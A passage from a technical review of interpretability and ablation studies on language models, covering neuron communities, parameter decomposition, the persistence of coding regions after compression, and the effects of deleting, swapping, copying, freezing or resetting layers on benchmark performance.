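On 10.3% of the held-out prompts, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer. The figure fell to 8.7% when the same community had to pass in at least four layers, and to 3.3% when it had to pass in at least twelve. Communities of at most 16 neurons passed all three tests in at least one layer on 6.7% of prompts.

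A prompt counts as covered even if the community accounts for only one layer's MLP at the last token, while all the other layers run normally. The figure therefore doesn't mean that researchers understand a tenth of what the model does. The remaining 89.7% of prompts may also have such groups. Attribution may have missed the relevant neurons, the prompts may have had too few examples of a behaviour, or the clustering may have split a group. The method doesn't cover computations that run across several token positions.

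Some of the coverage would occur by chance, because there are thousands of communities and many combinations of layers, and a prompt needs only one pass to count as covered. To test this, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities in a smaller run with one million prompts, keeping the number in each layer the same. The shuffled groups covered 2.91% of prompts and the real communities covered 9.94%, which is well above chance, though the baseline isn't negligible.

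Many of the covered behaviours are simple. A language model sorted the communities found with $\gamma=256$ by their apparent function. Common phrases such as "each other" made up 42.3% of these communities and 31.3% of the prompts they covered. Grammar accounted for 2.9% of communities but 15.3% of prompts, because a rule like the one for "an" applies very often. Retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic, accounted for 2.9% of prompts. The researchers warn that these labels may be wrong or too broad, but the causal tests don't depend on them.

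### One neuron, several functions

A long-standing objection to neuron experiments is that the neuron is the wrong unit to study. Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, and a function may be spread over many neurons that also serve other functions. Ablating such a neuron damages every function it serves, so a researcher who tests only one behaviour will describe the neuron's role too narrowly.

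The study of bias found this kind of sharing. In the Llama models, Martra and colleagues took the 1% of neurons with the highest scores for each of five categories, including age and religion. Any two categories had 20–32% of their combined neurons in common. For sets of equal size, this means each category shares about a third to a half of its neurons with the other. This overlap is hard to reconcile with the paper's own estimate that 66–88% of each category's neurons are unique to it.

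A neuron that helps with several tasks doesn't always have several functions. Shilov and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues, who found that the same 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B help with sums and with questions about months, weekdays and hours. All of these tasks can use addition, so the neurons may do the same thing in each. Shilov and colleagues also cite Arora and colleagues (2026), who compared neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are directions that a second network learns from a model's activations. For subject–verb agreement, circuits made of neurons were about as small and accurate as circuits made of these features, so neurons can be a good enough unit of analysis for some behaviours.

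Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full "an" group passed the tests, 99.7% ended in "an" as an article. This doesn't establish that the group does only one thing, because the figure covers only prompts on which the group was both necessary and sufficient. If one of its neurons also helped a different set of neurons with another task, ablating it could harm that task without the "an" group ever passing the sufficiency test. Ruling this out would require removing the six neurons and measuring the damage on a broad range of other text. The clustering has a related limit, because it assigns each neuron to only one group for each value of $\gamma$.

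### Dividing the weights instead of the neurons

Parameter decomposition responds to the objection by dropping the neuron as the unit. It tries to write a model's weights as a sum of pieces, each of which carries out one part of the computation. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a version in 2025, and Bushnaq is also one of the researchers behind neuron communities. For a single weight matrix,

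$$W=\sum_c P_c$$

An optimiser searches for simple pieces $P_c$ such that the model needs only a few of them on any one input. Stochastic parameter decomposition, a later version from the same year, makes each piece the product of a column vector and a row vector, $P_c=u_cv_c^{\top}$, and learns which pieces can be scaled down on a given input without changing the output.

A toy example shows the difference. Suppose two neurons receive two features, $a$ and $b$, and compute $n_1=a+b$ and $n_2=a-b$. A later layer recovers both features:

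$$\frac{n_1+n_2}{2}=a,\qquad \frac{n_1-n_2}{2}=b$$

If a researcher zeroes $n_1$, the later layer gets $(a-b)/2$ and $(b-a)/2$, so both features are wrong. A researcher who studied only $a$ might conclude that $n_1$ represents $a$. Now split the weights by feature:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Deleting the first piece gives $n_1=b$ and $n_2=-b$. The later layer then gets 0 for $a$ and the correct value for $b$. Each neuron has two functions here, while each piece of the weights has one.

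A neuron is a special case of such a piece, because its weights also form one row or column of a matrix. When a behaviour relies on a few whole neurons, as the "an" rule seems to, the two approaches could agree. Neurons have the advantage of coming with the model, whereas the pieces depend on an optimisation that can go wrong and on what the researcher counts as simple. The 2025 work tested the idea mainly on toy models whose correct decomposition was known, so it offers less direct evidence about large models than the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Parameter decomposition may be more useful for computations that no small group of neurons explains. A fair test would run both methods on the same prompts and count how many pieces or neurons each must keep to reach the same KL divergence.

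### Do these regions survive compression and fine-tuning?

Companies often compress or adapt a model before they deploy it, which changes the weights a researcher has studied. In *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a region that supports programming still does so after such changes. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. Their regions consist of individual weights rather than whole neurons, and these weights can be anywhere in the transformer layers.

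They scored each weight with another straight-line estimate, the weight times the gradient of the loss. The region contains the weights that rank in the top $k$ for program code but not in the top $k$ for Wikipedia text. With $k$ at 0.5% of the weights, zeroing the region in the original models had these effects:

| Model | | Programming | School maths | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Intact | 62.8% | 81.5% | 78.6% |
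| | Region removed | 0.0% | 18.0% | 68.4% |
| | Control removed | 59.8% | 74.5% | 77.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Intact | 38.4% | 54.0% | 82.4% |
| | Region removed | 0.0% | 32.0% | 80.8% |
| | Control removed | 32.3% | 39.0% | 80.4% |

The controls contained the same number of weights from each matrix as the region did, and the weights were of similar size. The region clearly matters for programming, but in Llama 3.1 8B it also matters a great deal for mathematics, so the label "coding region" reflects how Kum and colleagues found it more than the full range of what it does.

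They then compared each model with seven modified versions, for 21 pairs in all. Three versions stored the weights with only 4 bits each, three had 30% of their weights pruned, and one involved LoRA. Zeroing the original region in the modified model brought the programming score to zero or near zero in almost every pair. The controls kept 60.9% to 115.0% of the score.

Yet when Kum and colleagues repeated their search on the modified models, they often found different weights. Only 22.4–73.0% of the original region appeared in the new one, with a median of about 60%. When they changed only the sample of text used for the search, the regions overlapped by at least 92.7% on average, so sampling can't explain the difference.

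To see which weights mattered, they separately removed those in both regions, those only in the old one and those only in the new one. Removing the shared weights did the most damage in 20 of 21 pairs, even though they were sometimes the smallest set. But this alone brought the score to zero in only four pairs. The other weights therefore seem to contribute too, and a region can remain a good target for intervention even if a new search would pick out different weights.

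The pruning removed less than a third of the weights, so the evidence covers only mild changes, and each result comes from a single run. For the LoRA comparison, Kum and colleagues trained two copies of the same starting model on 500 general instructions, one by updating all its weights and the other with LoRA, then transferred the region from the first copy to the second. This comparison doesn't follow one model through further training. Whether a region survives long training on new material remains open.

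## Deleting, skipping and swapping whole layers

In 2024, two groups of researchers deleted middle layers from trained models, or ran them in the wrong order, and the models still predicted text fairly well. This is surprising given how much a single layer contains, which in Llama 3.1 8B is 32 attention heads and 14,336 MLP neurons. The results encouraged the view that many layers are redundant. Newer experiments have found that removing even one layer can ruin a model's performance on mathematics or code while its scores on other tests hardly change.

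### What happens to the residual sum

Let $x_l$ be the residual stream when layer $l$ begins, and let $f_l(x_l)$ be everything the layer's heads and MLP add to it:

$$x_{l+1}=x_l+f_l(x_l)$$

For two consecutive layers A and B that start from the stream $x$, the interventions give:

| Intervention | Stream after the two layers |
|---|---|
| None | $x+f_A(x)+f_B\big(x+f_A(x)\big)$ |
| Delete A | $x+f_B(x)$ |
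| Swap A and B | $x+f_B(x)+f_A\big(x+f_B(x)\big)$ |
| Replace B with a copy of A | $x+f_A(x)+f_A\big(x+f_A(x)\big)$ |

Skipping a span means deleting several consecutive layers, so that layer 20, for example, receives the stream that layer 10 produced. Deleting a layer for one run is a zero ablation of the whole layer, and deleting it permanently is pruning. Resetting a layer leaves it in place with untrained weights, so it still adds to the stream.

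The model can run after all of these changes because every layer takes in and returns vectors of the same size, and $x$ always passes through. To see how far the result will be from normal, we can approximate B's response to A's output with a straight line, $f_B(x+f_A)\approx f_B+J_Bf_A$, where $J_B$ is the matrix of B's derivatives at $x$. The changes from the intact stream are then

$$\begin{aligned}
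\text{delete A:}\quad & -f_A-J_Bf_A\\
\text{swap:}\quad & J_Af_B-J_Bf_A\\
\text{copy A over B:}\quad & (f_A-f_B)+(J_A-J_B)f_A
\end{aligned}$$

Deleting a layer removes its whole output. Swapping layers A and B keeps both outputs, and the only error comes from how each layer responds to the other's output. Replacing B with a copy of A removes B's output and adds A's a second time.

Suppose the residual stream holds two numbers, starts at $(0,0)$ and must end at $(1,1)$. Layer A adds 1 to the first number. In one version of the model, layer B then adds 1 to the second number, and in the other it copies the first number into the second.

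| | B works independently | B needs A's output |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| A deleted | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| A and B swapped | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| B replaced with a copy of A | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

In the first version, swapping the two layers does no harm, even though both are necessary and do different things. So a model can tolerate swaps without having redundant layers.

*QTALE* (2026) gives the usual argument for pruning layers: if $x_{l+1}$ is very similar to $x_l$, removing the layer should have little effect on the prediction. It adds that removing more than about 20% of the layers typically greatly reduces accuracy. The argument works well when the layer's update $f_l$ is tiny, but a particular task can still depend on a small change to the residual stream.

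### The first layer and the middle layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted and swapped layers in four GPT-2 models (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters) and four Pythia models (410 million to 6.9 billion) without retraining them. They used one million tokens of text similar to the models' training data and measured how often the edited model ranked the same token first as the original did. They report that the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy. That range can't include the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic and made the model spread its probability over many tokens instead of concentrating it on one wrong token.

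Lad and colleagues think the first layer extends the embedding. Because Pythia's attention blocks and MLPs run in parallel, its first MLP receives only the current token. Deleting the first layer feeds the second layer raw embeddings, which it never received in training.

Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in Pythia, but most of GPT-2's predictions stayed the same. In the middle layers of both kinds of model, a swap did less harm than a deletion, as we would expect from the formulas above. GPT-2 was more robust overall, perhaps because its training included dropout or because each of its layers has fewer parameters.

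The first layer's special role can distort comparisons with removing random layers. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, studied Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 6 layers with ordinary attention and 18 with a variant that needs less compute. Removing the 6 attention layers raised perplexity from 7.6 to 625. Removing 6 random layers raised it to an average of 41,154 over five trials, which makes the attention layers look relatively dispensable.

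But removing one random set, which included the first layer, gave a perplexity of 204,370, while removing the other four gave an average of 350. Excluding that trial, removing the attention layers did more harm than removing random ones. The attention layers never include the first layer, so a matched control should have left it in place too.

### Why copies are worse than gaps

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, tried more drastic changes on Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers. They chose a block of layers around the centre and varied its size. They scored the model on five benchmarks, including science questions, common sense and school maths problems, and rescaled each score so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the intact model. From most to least harmful, the interventions were:

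1. Replace every layer in the block with a copy of the centre layer.
2. Skip the block.
3. Run the layers side by side on the same input and average their outputs.
4. Run them in reverse order.
5. Run them in random order.
6. Run them side by side, average, and feed the average back in, three times over.

Sun and colleagues found that performance declined gradually when they skipped a few middle layers. Llama-2-13B and 70B showed a similar trend when compared at the same proportion of skipped layers. Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order. Replacing middle layers with copies of the centre layer quickly reduced Llama-2-7B's performance to the level of guessing.

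The layers in the block can't all be doing the same thing, because then overwriting their weights with those of one of them would change nothing. The skipping and reordering results suggest the weaker claim that the middle layers can work with one another's outputs. Reordering did less harm than skipping, so the layers still contributed something useful when they ran in the wrong place.

Replacing layers with copies does more damage than skipping them because the copies make the same kind of addition to the stream again and again, as in the $(2,0)$ of the toy example. Skipping leaves the stream close to what the later layers received in training. Sun and colleagues found that skipping preserved the usual similarity between layers. With copies, the stream drifted out of its normal range, and its variance grew sharply in the last two layers. The severe drop in performance with copies therefore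 shows that the layers differ, but its size doesn't measure how much.

### Two tests of redundancy that disagree

Copying one layer over a single neighbour is much gentler than filling a whole block with copies. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared this test with swapping. Let $M$ be the intact model, $M_{i\leftarrow j}$ the model with layer $j$'s weights copied over layer $i$, and $M_{i\leftrightarrow j}$ the model with the two layers swapped. Averaging the KL divergence over a set of prompts gives two distances:

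$$\begin{aligned}
d_{\text{replace}}(i,j)&=\max\Big(D_{\text{KL}}(M\,\|\,M_{i\leftarrow j}),\;D_{\text{KL}}(M\,\|\,M_{j\leftarrow i})\Big)\\
d_{\text{swap}}(i,j)&=D_{\text{KL}}(M\,\|\,M_{i\leftrightarrow j})
\end{aligned}$$

In GPT-2 Medium, 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs of layers had a replacement distance below 0.10, and the first pair had a distance of 2.60. In Llama 3.1 8B, 27 of 31 pairs were below 0.05. In these two models, one middle layer can usually replace its neighbour, though a whole block of copies would probably fail. This may be partly because many of these layers do little on ordinary text. Deleting layer 5 of GPT-2 Medium raised perplexity by only 5.1%.

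Garcia then used each distance to choose which layers to delete. The table gives the rise in perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text, with the deleted layers in brackets. A third method, Block Influence, comes from the pruning technique ShortGPT and removes the layers that change the direction of the stream the least.

| Layers deleted | Chosen by | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap distance | +2.5% (17) | +9.2% (25) |
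| 1 | Replacement distance | +11.2% (32) | +9.2% (11) |
| 1 | Random choice | +6.6% (10) | +20.2% (3) |
| 3 | Swap distance | +10.2% (15, 17, 20) | +40.3% (24, 25, 26) |
| 3 | Replacement distance | +48.1% (28, 31, 32) | +39.1% (9, 10, 11) |
| 3 | Random choice | +17.2% (10, 20, 25) | +40.4% (14, 19, 22) |
| 3 | Block Influence | +20.3% (7, 11, 17) | +489.5% (2, 3, 5) |

In Qwen3-8B, deleting the late layers picked by the replacement test did far more damage than deleting the randomly chosen ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two tests picked entirely different layers and did about equally well, but with three deletions they were barely better than a single random draw. The swap test's advantage in Qwen3-8B also depended partly on Garcia choosing all three layers within a cluster (layers 15 to 21), which gave the 10.2% figure. Spreading the deletions out raised it to 15.3%.

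The disagreement makes sense because neither test measures the effect of deleting a layer. Two layers have a low swap distance if their outputs are small, and deleting one should then be safe. But they can also have a low swap distance because they do independent jobs, and then both may be necessary. A low replacement distance doesn't show that a layer can be deleted either. If two identical layers each add 1 to a number that must reach 2, either can replace the other, but the model needs both.

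Deleting several layers together also does more damage than the results for single layers suggest. In GPT-2 Medium, deleting layers 5, 13 and 15 separately raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%, which adds up to 17.0%. Deleting all three together raised it by 22.3%.

### Mathematics and code after losing one layer

Perplexity averages over every token in a text, so it can stay low even when a model loses an ability that only a few tokens require. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) deleted one layer at a time from Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B by setting all the layer's weights to zero. They tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and on harder competition problems.

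Deleting certain layers, mainly layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama, reduced accuracy by 60–80%. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the largest drops were only 10–30%. Qwen without layer 23 still wrote fluent text, so the damage was selective. But deleting one of the earliest layers, either layer 1 in Qwen or one of the first two in Llama, left the model unable to write coherently.

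The same layers mattered in versions of the models that had gone through instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or distillation (training on another model's answers). Nepal and colleagues conclude that these layers become important during pre-training and that later training leaves this largely unchanged.

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to programming and summarisation, using instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Removing certain single layers sharply reduced scores on GSM8K and on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, but the sensitive layers differed between models and tasks. News summaries were mostly little affected, except when the deletion disrupted the model's writing in general. A few layers, including some early ones in Qwen and some deep ones in Llama,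 hardly mattered for any of the tasks.

The pruned models often set up a problem correctly and then miscalculated. One worked out that Gary had 32 chickens each laying 6 eggs a day, and then gave $32\times6$ as 364 instead of 192. Deleting Qwen's layer 23 produced many more mismatched brackets in code.

Long answers give a model more chances to fail, so answer length alone might have explained the poor maths scores. To check this, Shrestha and colleagues tested Llama on 200 short problems such as "(7 + 5) - 6" and looked only at the first token of the answer. Accuracy still fell substantially when they removed layers near the middle, so some deletions damage the calculation itself.

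Repetitive or rambling text doesn't explain the failures either. Removing layers near those where Qwen and Llama lost most of their maths and coding ability left their writing largely intact. Removing layer 24 made Mistral ramble after giving a valid answer, but didn't lower its task scores.

### Picking an answer and writing one

The scoring method can decide whether a layer looks important. A multiple-choice benchmark often doesn't ask the model to write anything. For a question $q$ with options $o_1,\dots,o_K$, the scorer takes

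$$\hat o=\arg\max_{k}\;\ln P(o_k\mid q)$$

so the right option only has to be more probable than the other options. Suppose that after a deletion, the model gives the correct letter "B" a probability of 0.05, each of the other three letters 0.02, and the word "The" 0.6. The multiple-choice scorer counts this as correct. If the model had to write its answer, it would start with "The", and the result would depend on everything that followed.

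Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, deleted single layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. They scored the same questions in three ways, using the likelihood of the options, the probability of the answer text as a continuation, and the answers the models wrote. With the two likelihood methods, scores fell mainly when one of the earliest layers was deleted. When the models wrote their answers, deleting any one of many middle and deep layers also caused a substantial drop.

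This is the clearest evidence that the conclusion depends on how the model is tested, because the questions stay the same. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to multi-step reasoning and coherence over long passages. Some of it might have a simpler cause, such as a damaged model picking the right option but no longer stating it in a form the scorer recognises.

Their results on other benchmarks varied just as much. The numbers below are the largest drops in accuracy (on a scale from 0 to 1) after deleting one layer:

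| Model | Test | How the model answers | Largest drop | Most sensitive layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Common sense (HellaSwag) | Picks an option | 0.3 | Early |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Maths (MathQA) | Picks an option | 0.06 | Early, some middle |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Looking up a stored value | Likelihood scoring | 0.8 | First few |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Maths (GSM8K) | Writes a solution | 0.6 or more | Early and middle |
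| Qwen3-8B | Maths (GSM8K) | Writes a solution | More than 0.5 | 6, 23 and 35 |

Song and colleagues found that removing certain heads in layer 35, the last layer of Qwen3-8B, reduced accuracy by about 0.6, and they call these "reasoning heads". The label seems premature. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding follow this layer, so its heads affect later steps only through the token the model outputs. The heads may carry out part of the reasoning or may just be needed to output the right token.

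Removing layers harms very long answers even more. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Qwen3-8B and tested it on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems that take thousands of tokens to solve. The AIME24 score was close to zero by the time they had removed 10% of the layers, while the MMLU score had declined only gradually.

In one experiment, performance on AIME24 reportedly collapsed after a single layer was deleted. But in a separate experiment that limited the number of reasoning tokens, Qwen3-8B without one layer still improved as the limit rose, and it collapsed only after losing two or three layers. The smaller s1.1-7B was more fragile and often got stuck repeating itself after losing one layer. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples helped, but it didn't restore the ability to benefit from longer reasoning.

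Simple arithmetic shows why length matters so much. Suppose a deletion lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99.9% to 99%, and one wrong step spoils the answer:

| Steps in the answer | Intact model succeeds | Model without the layer succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 90.4% |
| 500 | 60.6% | 0.7% |

Real models can detect and correct mistakes, so they should do better than this. The example still shows how a deletion that looks harmless on a one-step test could destroy performance on a task with many steps.

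### How much retraining recovers

Pruned models usually get further training, so Shrestha and colleagues also measured performance after that training. They removed a quarter of the layers, chosen by Block Influence, and fine-tuned the models on answers written by the intact versions. The table shows how much of its original score each model kept.

| Model | Multiple choice (7 tests) | Generative (4 tests) | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | Summaries |
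|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 85.9% | 45.5% | 25.9% | 38.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3% | 63.4% | 75.8% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.5% | 46.8% | 32.9% | 28.3% | 86.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 82.1% | 42.1% | 39.5% | 50.9% | 6.6% |

The fourth generative test, which the table leaves out, was another set of programming problems.

These percentages exaggerate the gap between the two kinds of test. A model that guesses at random scores 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options and 50% on those with two, but close to zero on GSM8K. Guessing would keep about 52% of Llama's multiple-choice score. If we rescale each multiple-choice test so that guessing counts as zero, Llama keeps roughly 76% of its score instead of 90%, and the gap between the multiple-choice and generative tests shrinks from 27 points to about 12.

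Summarisation mostly survived the loss of one layer, but Mistral kept only 6.6% of its summarisation score after losing a quarter of its layers, so we can't treat the task as robust in general.

More closely targeted training restored only part of the lost accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues removed seven or eight layers from three of the models, then updated all the remaining weights on GSM8K solutions. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. Qwen reached 65.2%, compared with 89.4% intact, and Mistral reached 11.3%, compared with 46.1%. The remaining layers can learn much of the task, at least in Llama and Qwen, but the recovery doesn't show that they could already do it when the other layers were removed.

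### Gradual refinement, stages or easy tests

Lad and colleagues proposed that models process text in four stages:

| Stage | Depth | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Combine tokens into words and names | Deletion is catastrophic; heads attend mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Up to about halfway | Work out properties of the text | Probes become more accurate, but the next-token prediction barely forms |
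| Prediction ensembling | Second half | Turn these properties into candidate tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Remove features and tokens that no longer fit | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

To see when a prediction forms, they applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer. This intermediate prediction moved quickly towards the final one only after about half the layers. They warn that the boundaries are fuzzy and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

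The deletion results support only part of this scheme. Deleting a middle layer did little damage, but deleting the first layer did much more, as did deleting the last layer in Pythia. The evidence for separating the second and third stages comes from probes, neuron counts and intermediate predictions, which describe the activations but don't show what the model depends on.

The shuffling experiments are some evidence against a strict boundary there. Sun and colleagues shuffled blocks centred on the middle of Llama-2-7B, which would have mixed layers from both stages, and performance declined only gradually. The critical layers for mathematics also differ in position between models. They are around the middle of Llama-3.1-8B but more than four fifths of the way through Qwen-2.5-7B.

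Gradual refinement (the iterative inference hypothesis) more easily explains why swaps and deletions have mild effects on ordinary text. Later layers can also compensate for part of the loss, as McGrath and colleagues found in a Chinchilla-type model. But the layers can't all be repeating the same refinement step, because using copies of one layer did so much damage. Gradual refinement also doesn't explain why losing layer 23 in Qwen harms arithmetic so much more than factual recall. Different layers may refine different parts of the prediction, and some parts may depend on a single layer.

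The remaining possibility is that the early tests were too easy to reveal the damage. The MMLU comparison supports this, but the distinction between multiple-choice and written answers doesn't fully explain the difference. Scores on TriviaQA and the summaries held up after most single deletions even though both required written answers, while scores on the first-token arithmetic test did not, even though it needed only one token. The fragile tasks all need exact intermediate results, so a nearly right number or bracket doesn't help.

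The most plausible account on present evidence is that models process most ordinary tokens by gradual refinement, while some calculations depend heavily on particular layers. Lad et al. and Nepal et al. both used zero ablation. Repeating the experiment on Qwen's layer 23 with mean ablation instead would help show whether arithmetic needs what the layer computes from the problem or only its constant output.

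## Freezing and resetting layers

Freezing a layer's weights tests whether a model can learn something new without changing that layer, whereas deleting the layer shows what the model loses without it. A frozen layer still processes its input during training, and gradients pass back through it, so training can update the layers before it.

### Where a model can learn and where it computes

Take a model with two layers, each of which multiplies its input by one number:

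$$\hat y=b\,a\,x$$

Both numbers start at 1, so the model returns its input. A new task asks for $2x$ instead. With the loss $\mathcal L=\tfrac12(\hat y-2x)^2$, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial a}=(\hat y-2x)\,b\,x,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial b}=(\hat y-2x)\,a\,x$$

If we freeze the second layer, $b$ stays at 1 but still appears in the gradient for $a$, so the first layer can learn the whole correction. If we freeze the first layer, the second layer can learn it instead. If we train both in small steps, they share it equally. The table shows the output for $x=1$, where the right answer is 2.

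| Layers trained | $a$ | $b$ | Output | Output with $a$ set to 0 | Output with $a$ reset to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 | 0 | 1.41 |
| First only | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Second only | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Freezing either layer does no harm, so neither one in particular has to change. But zeroing the first layer always destroys the output, because every version of the model uses both layers to compute its answer. The correction belongs in the second layer only in the model whose first layer was frozen, so a researcher who sees no loss after freezing the first layer can't conclude that the correction belongs in the second layer of the other versions.

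Resetting a layer to its starting weights after training tests whether the finished model relies on what the layer learned. Freezing the layer during training instead tests whether it had to learn that for the model to do the task. When both layers have learned, resetting $a$ makes the model's answer wrong, even though the model could have learned the task with $a$ frozen at the same value.

### How many layers of BERT had to change

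Freezing experiments on transformers began with models like BERT, which researchers fine-tuned separately for each task with a small added output layer. In *What Would Elsa Do?*, Lee, Tang and Lin (2019) froze the embeddings and the first $N$ layers, then trained the rest. They looked for the fewest trained layers that kept at least 90% of the score from full fine-tuning on every task except CoLA, which they excluded as an outlier. BERT needed 3 of its 12 layers trained, and RoBERTa, a similar model with longer pre-training, needed 5 of 12. The larger versions needed 6 and 7 of 24, respectively.

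The table gives the scores for the 12-layer BERT. The last column shows how much of the gain from training all the layers, rather than none, remains when only the last three are trained.

| Task | All layers trained | Last three | None | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical sentences (CoLA) | 58.3 | 47.5 | 29.4 | 63% |
| Film review sentiment (SST-2) | 92.7 | 90.8 | 84.9 | 76% |
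| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 90.3 | 85.4 | 81.5 | 44% |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 88.8 | 88.0 | 78.1 | 93% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 87.9 | 85.3 | 72.0 | 84% |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 84.2 | 82.0 | 56.4 | 92% |
| Question and answer pairs (QNLI) | 91.4 | 89.5 | 74.5 | 89% |
| Entailment, small dataset (RTE) | 67.6 | 62.3 | 57.5 | 48% |

The 90% threshold is lenient, because BERT reaches it on sentiment and paraphrases without training any layer. The last column varies more between tasks. Training three layers is nearly enough for entailment and sentence similarity but delivers less than half of the gain on paraphrases.

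Training more layers didn't always help. On film reviews, the 24-layer models scored slightly higher when Lee and colleagues froze the first 12 to 16 layers than when they trained the whole model.

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, compared more varied tasks. They fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT on MNLI, on SQuAD (finding the answer to a question in a passage) and on dependency parsing (mapping the grammatical relations between words). In a second experiment, they cut off the upper layers and fine-tuned the rest.

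| Task | Freezing from the bottom | Layers enough after cutting off the top |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Accuracy fell significantly only when the freeze reached the last two layers | 3 |
| SQuAD | Score fell significantly when three or fewer layers could change | 5 |
| Dependency parsing | Score fell sooner than on the other two tasks | More than for the other two |

A frozen upper layer still contributes what it learned in pre-training. The second experiment removes that contribution by cutting layers off, so it gives a rough idea of how much depth a task needs, rather than how much the pre-trained weights have to change.

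Merchant and colleagues also measured where ordinary fine-tuning had altered the activations. For SQuAD, the activations stayed close to the original model's up to layer 7 and then diverged quickly. For parsing, they began to diverge at layer 4 or 5. So the layers that changed most were roughly the ones that had to change, though the toy model shows that this isn't always true.

Parsing is surprising because probes can read a lot of grammatical information from BERT before fine-tuning. Merchant and colleagues suggest that building a tree takes several layers, so the model must change in earlier layers to use the information. Whatever the reason, finding information in a layer's activations doesn't show which layers must change before the model can use it.

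Both studies froze layers from the bottom up, so they always trained the last layers. Their results show how many upper layers are enough to learn the tasks, but not that lower layers would have learned them less well.

### Resetting a layer to its starting weights

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, introduced the resetting test. Let $\theta_d^0$ be the random weights of layer $d$ before training and $\theta_d^T$ its weights after $T$ epochs. The test puts the old weights back into one layer of the finished network,

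$$(\theta_1^T,\dots,\theta_{d-1}^T,\;\theta_d^0,\;\theta_{d+1}^T,\dots,\theta_D^T)$$

and measures the error without any further training. A variant draws new random weights from the same distribution. Zhang and colleagues called a layer ambient if the change did negligible harm and critical otherwise. They set no general cutoff, because in their experiments the two groups were far apart.

The networks tested were all image classifiers, and none was a transformer. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, resetting a layer was very harmful only if it was the first layer. But giving any layer new random weights reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

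The toy model can explain this difference. Suppose $a$ starts at −1 and training moves it only to −1.1, while $b$ learns to be −2. The output for $x=1$ is then 2.2. Resetting $a$ to −1 gives 2, which is close to 2.2, but a new random value of 0.8 gives −1.6, which has the wrong sign. The second layer has adapted to the first layer's particular random starting value. An ambient layer may therefore be necessary even though training barely changed its weights.

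However, the distance a layer's weights had moved didn't clearly predict whether resetting the layer would do harm. More layers were ambient in wider networks and on easier images, which suggests that a large network learning a simple task can leave much of its capacity untrained.

The results were different for ResNets, whose blocks add their outputs to a running sum, much as transformer layers do. Their critical layers were spread through the network instead of concentrated at the bottom, and many blocks could be given new random weights with little harm. This is probably because the running sum outweighs what a single block adds to it.

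Layers that are ambient individually are usually not ambient together. Resetting all of them at once seriously damaged the deeper ResNets, but about half could be reset if they were chosen carefully, for example by taking every other block. Zhang and colleagues then trained new networks with most of the blocks frozen at their random starting weights, and others without those blocks. The table gives the error rates.

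| Network and images | Fully trained | One block reset (average) | Most blocks frozen from the start | Same blocks left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40% | 9.77% | 11.74% | 9.23% |
| ResNet152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54% | 8.74% | 9.17% | 9.23% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 34.74% | 38.54% | 44.36% | 41.50% |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 31.74% | 32.42% | 35.75% | 41.50% |

Freezing the blocks from the start did much less harm than resetting them together after training. We would expect this from the toy model, since the other layers can learn to make up for a block that is frozen throughout training.

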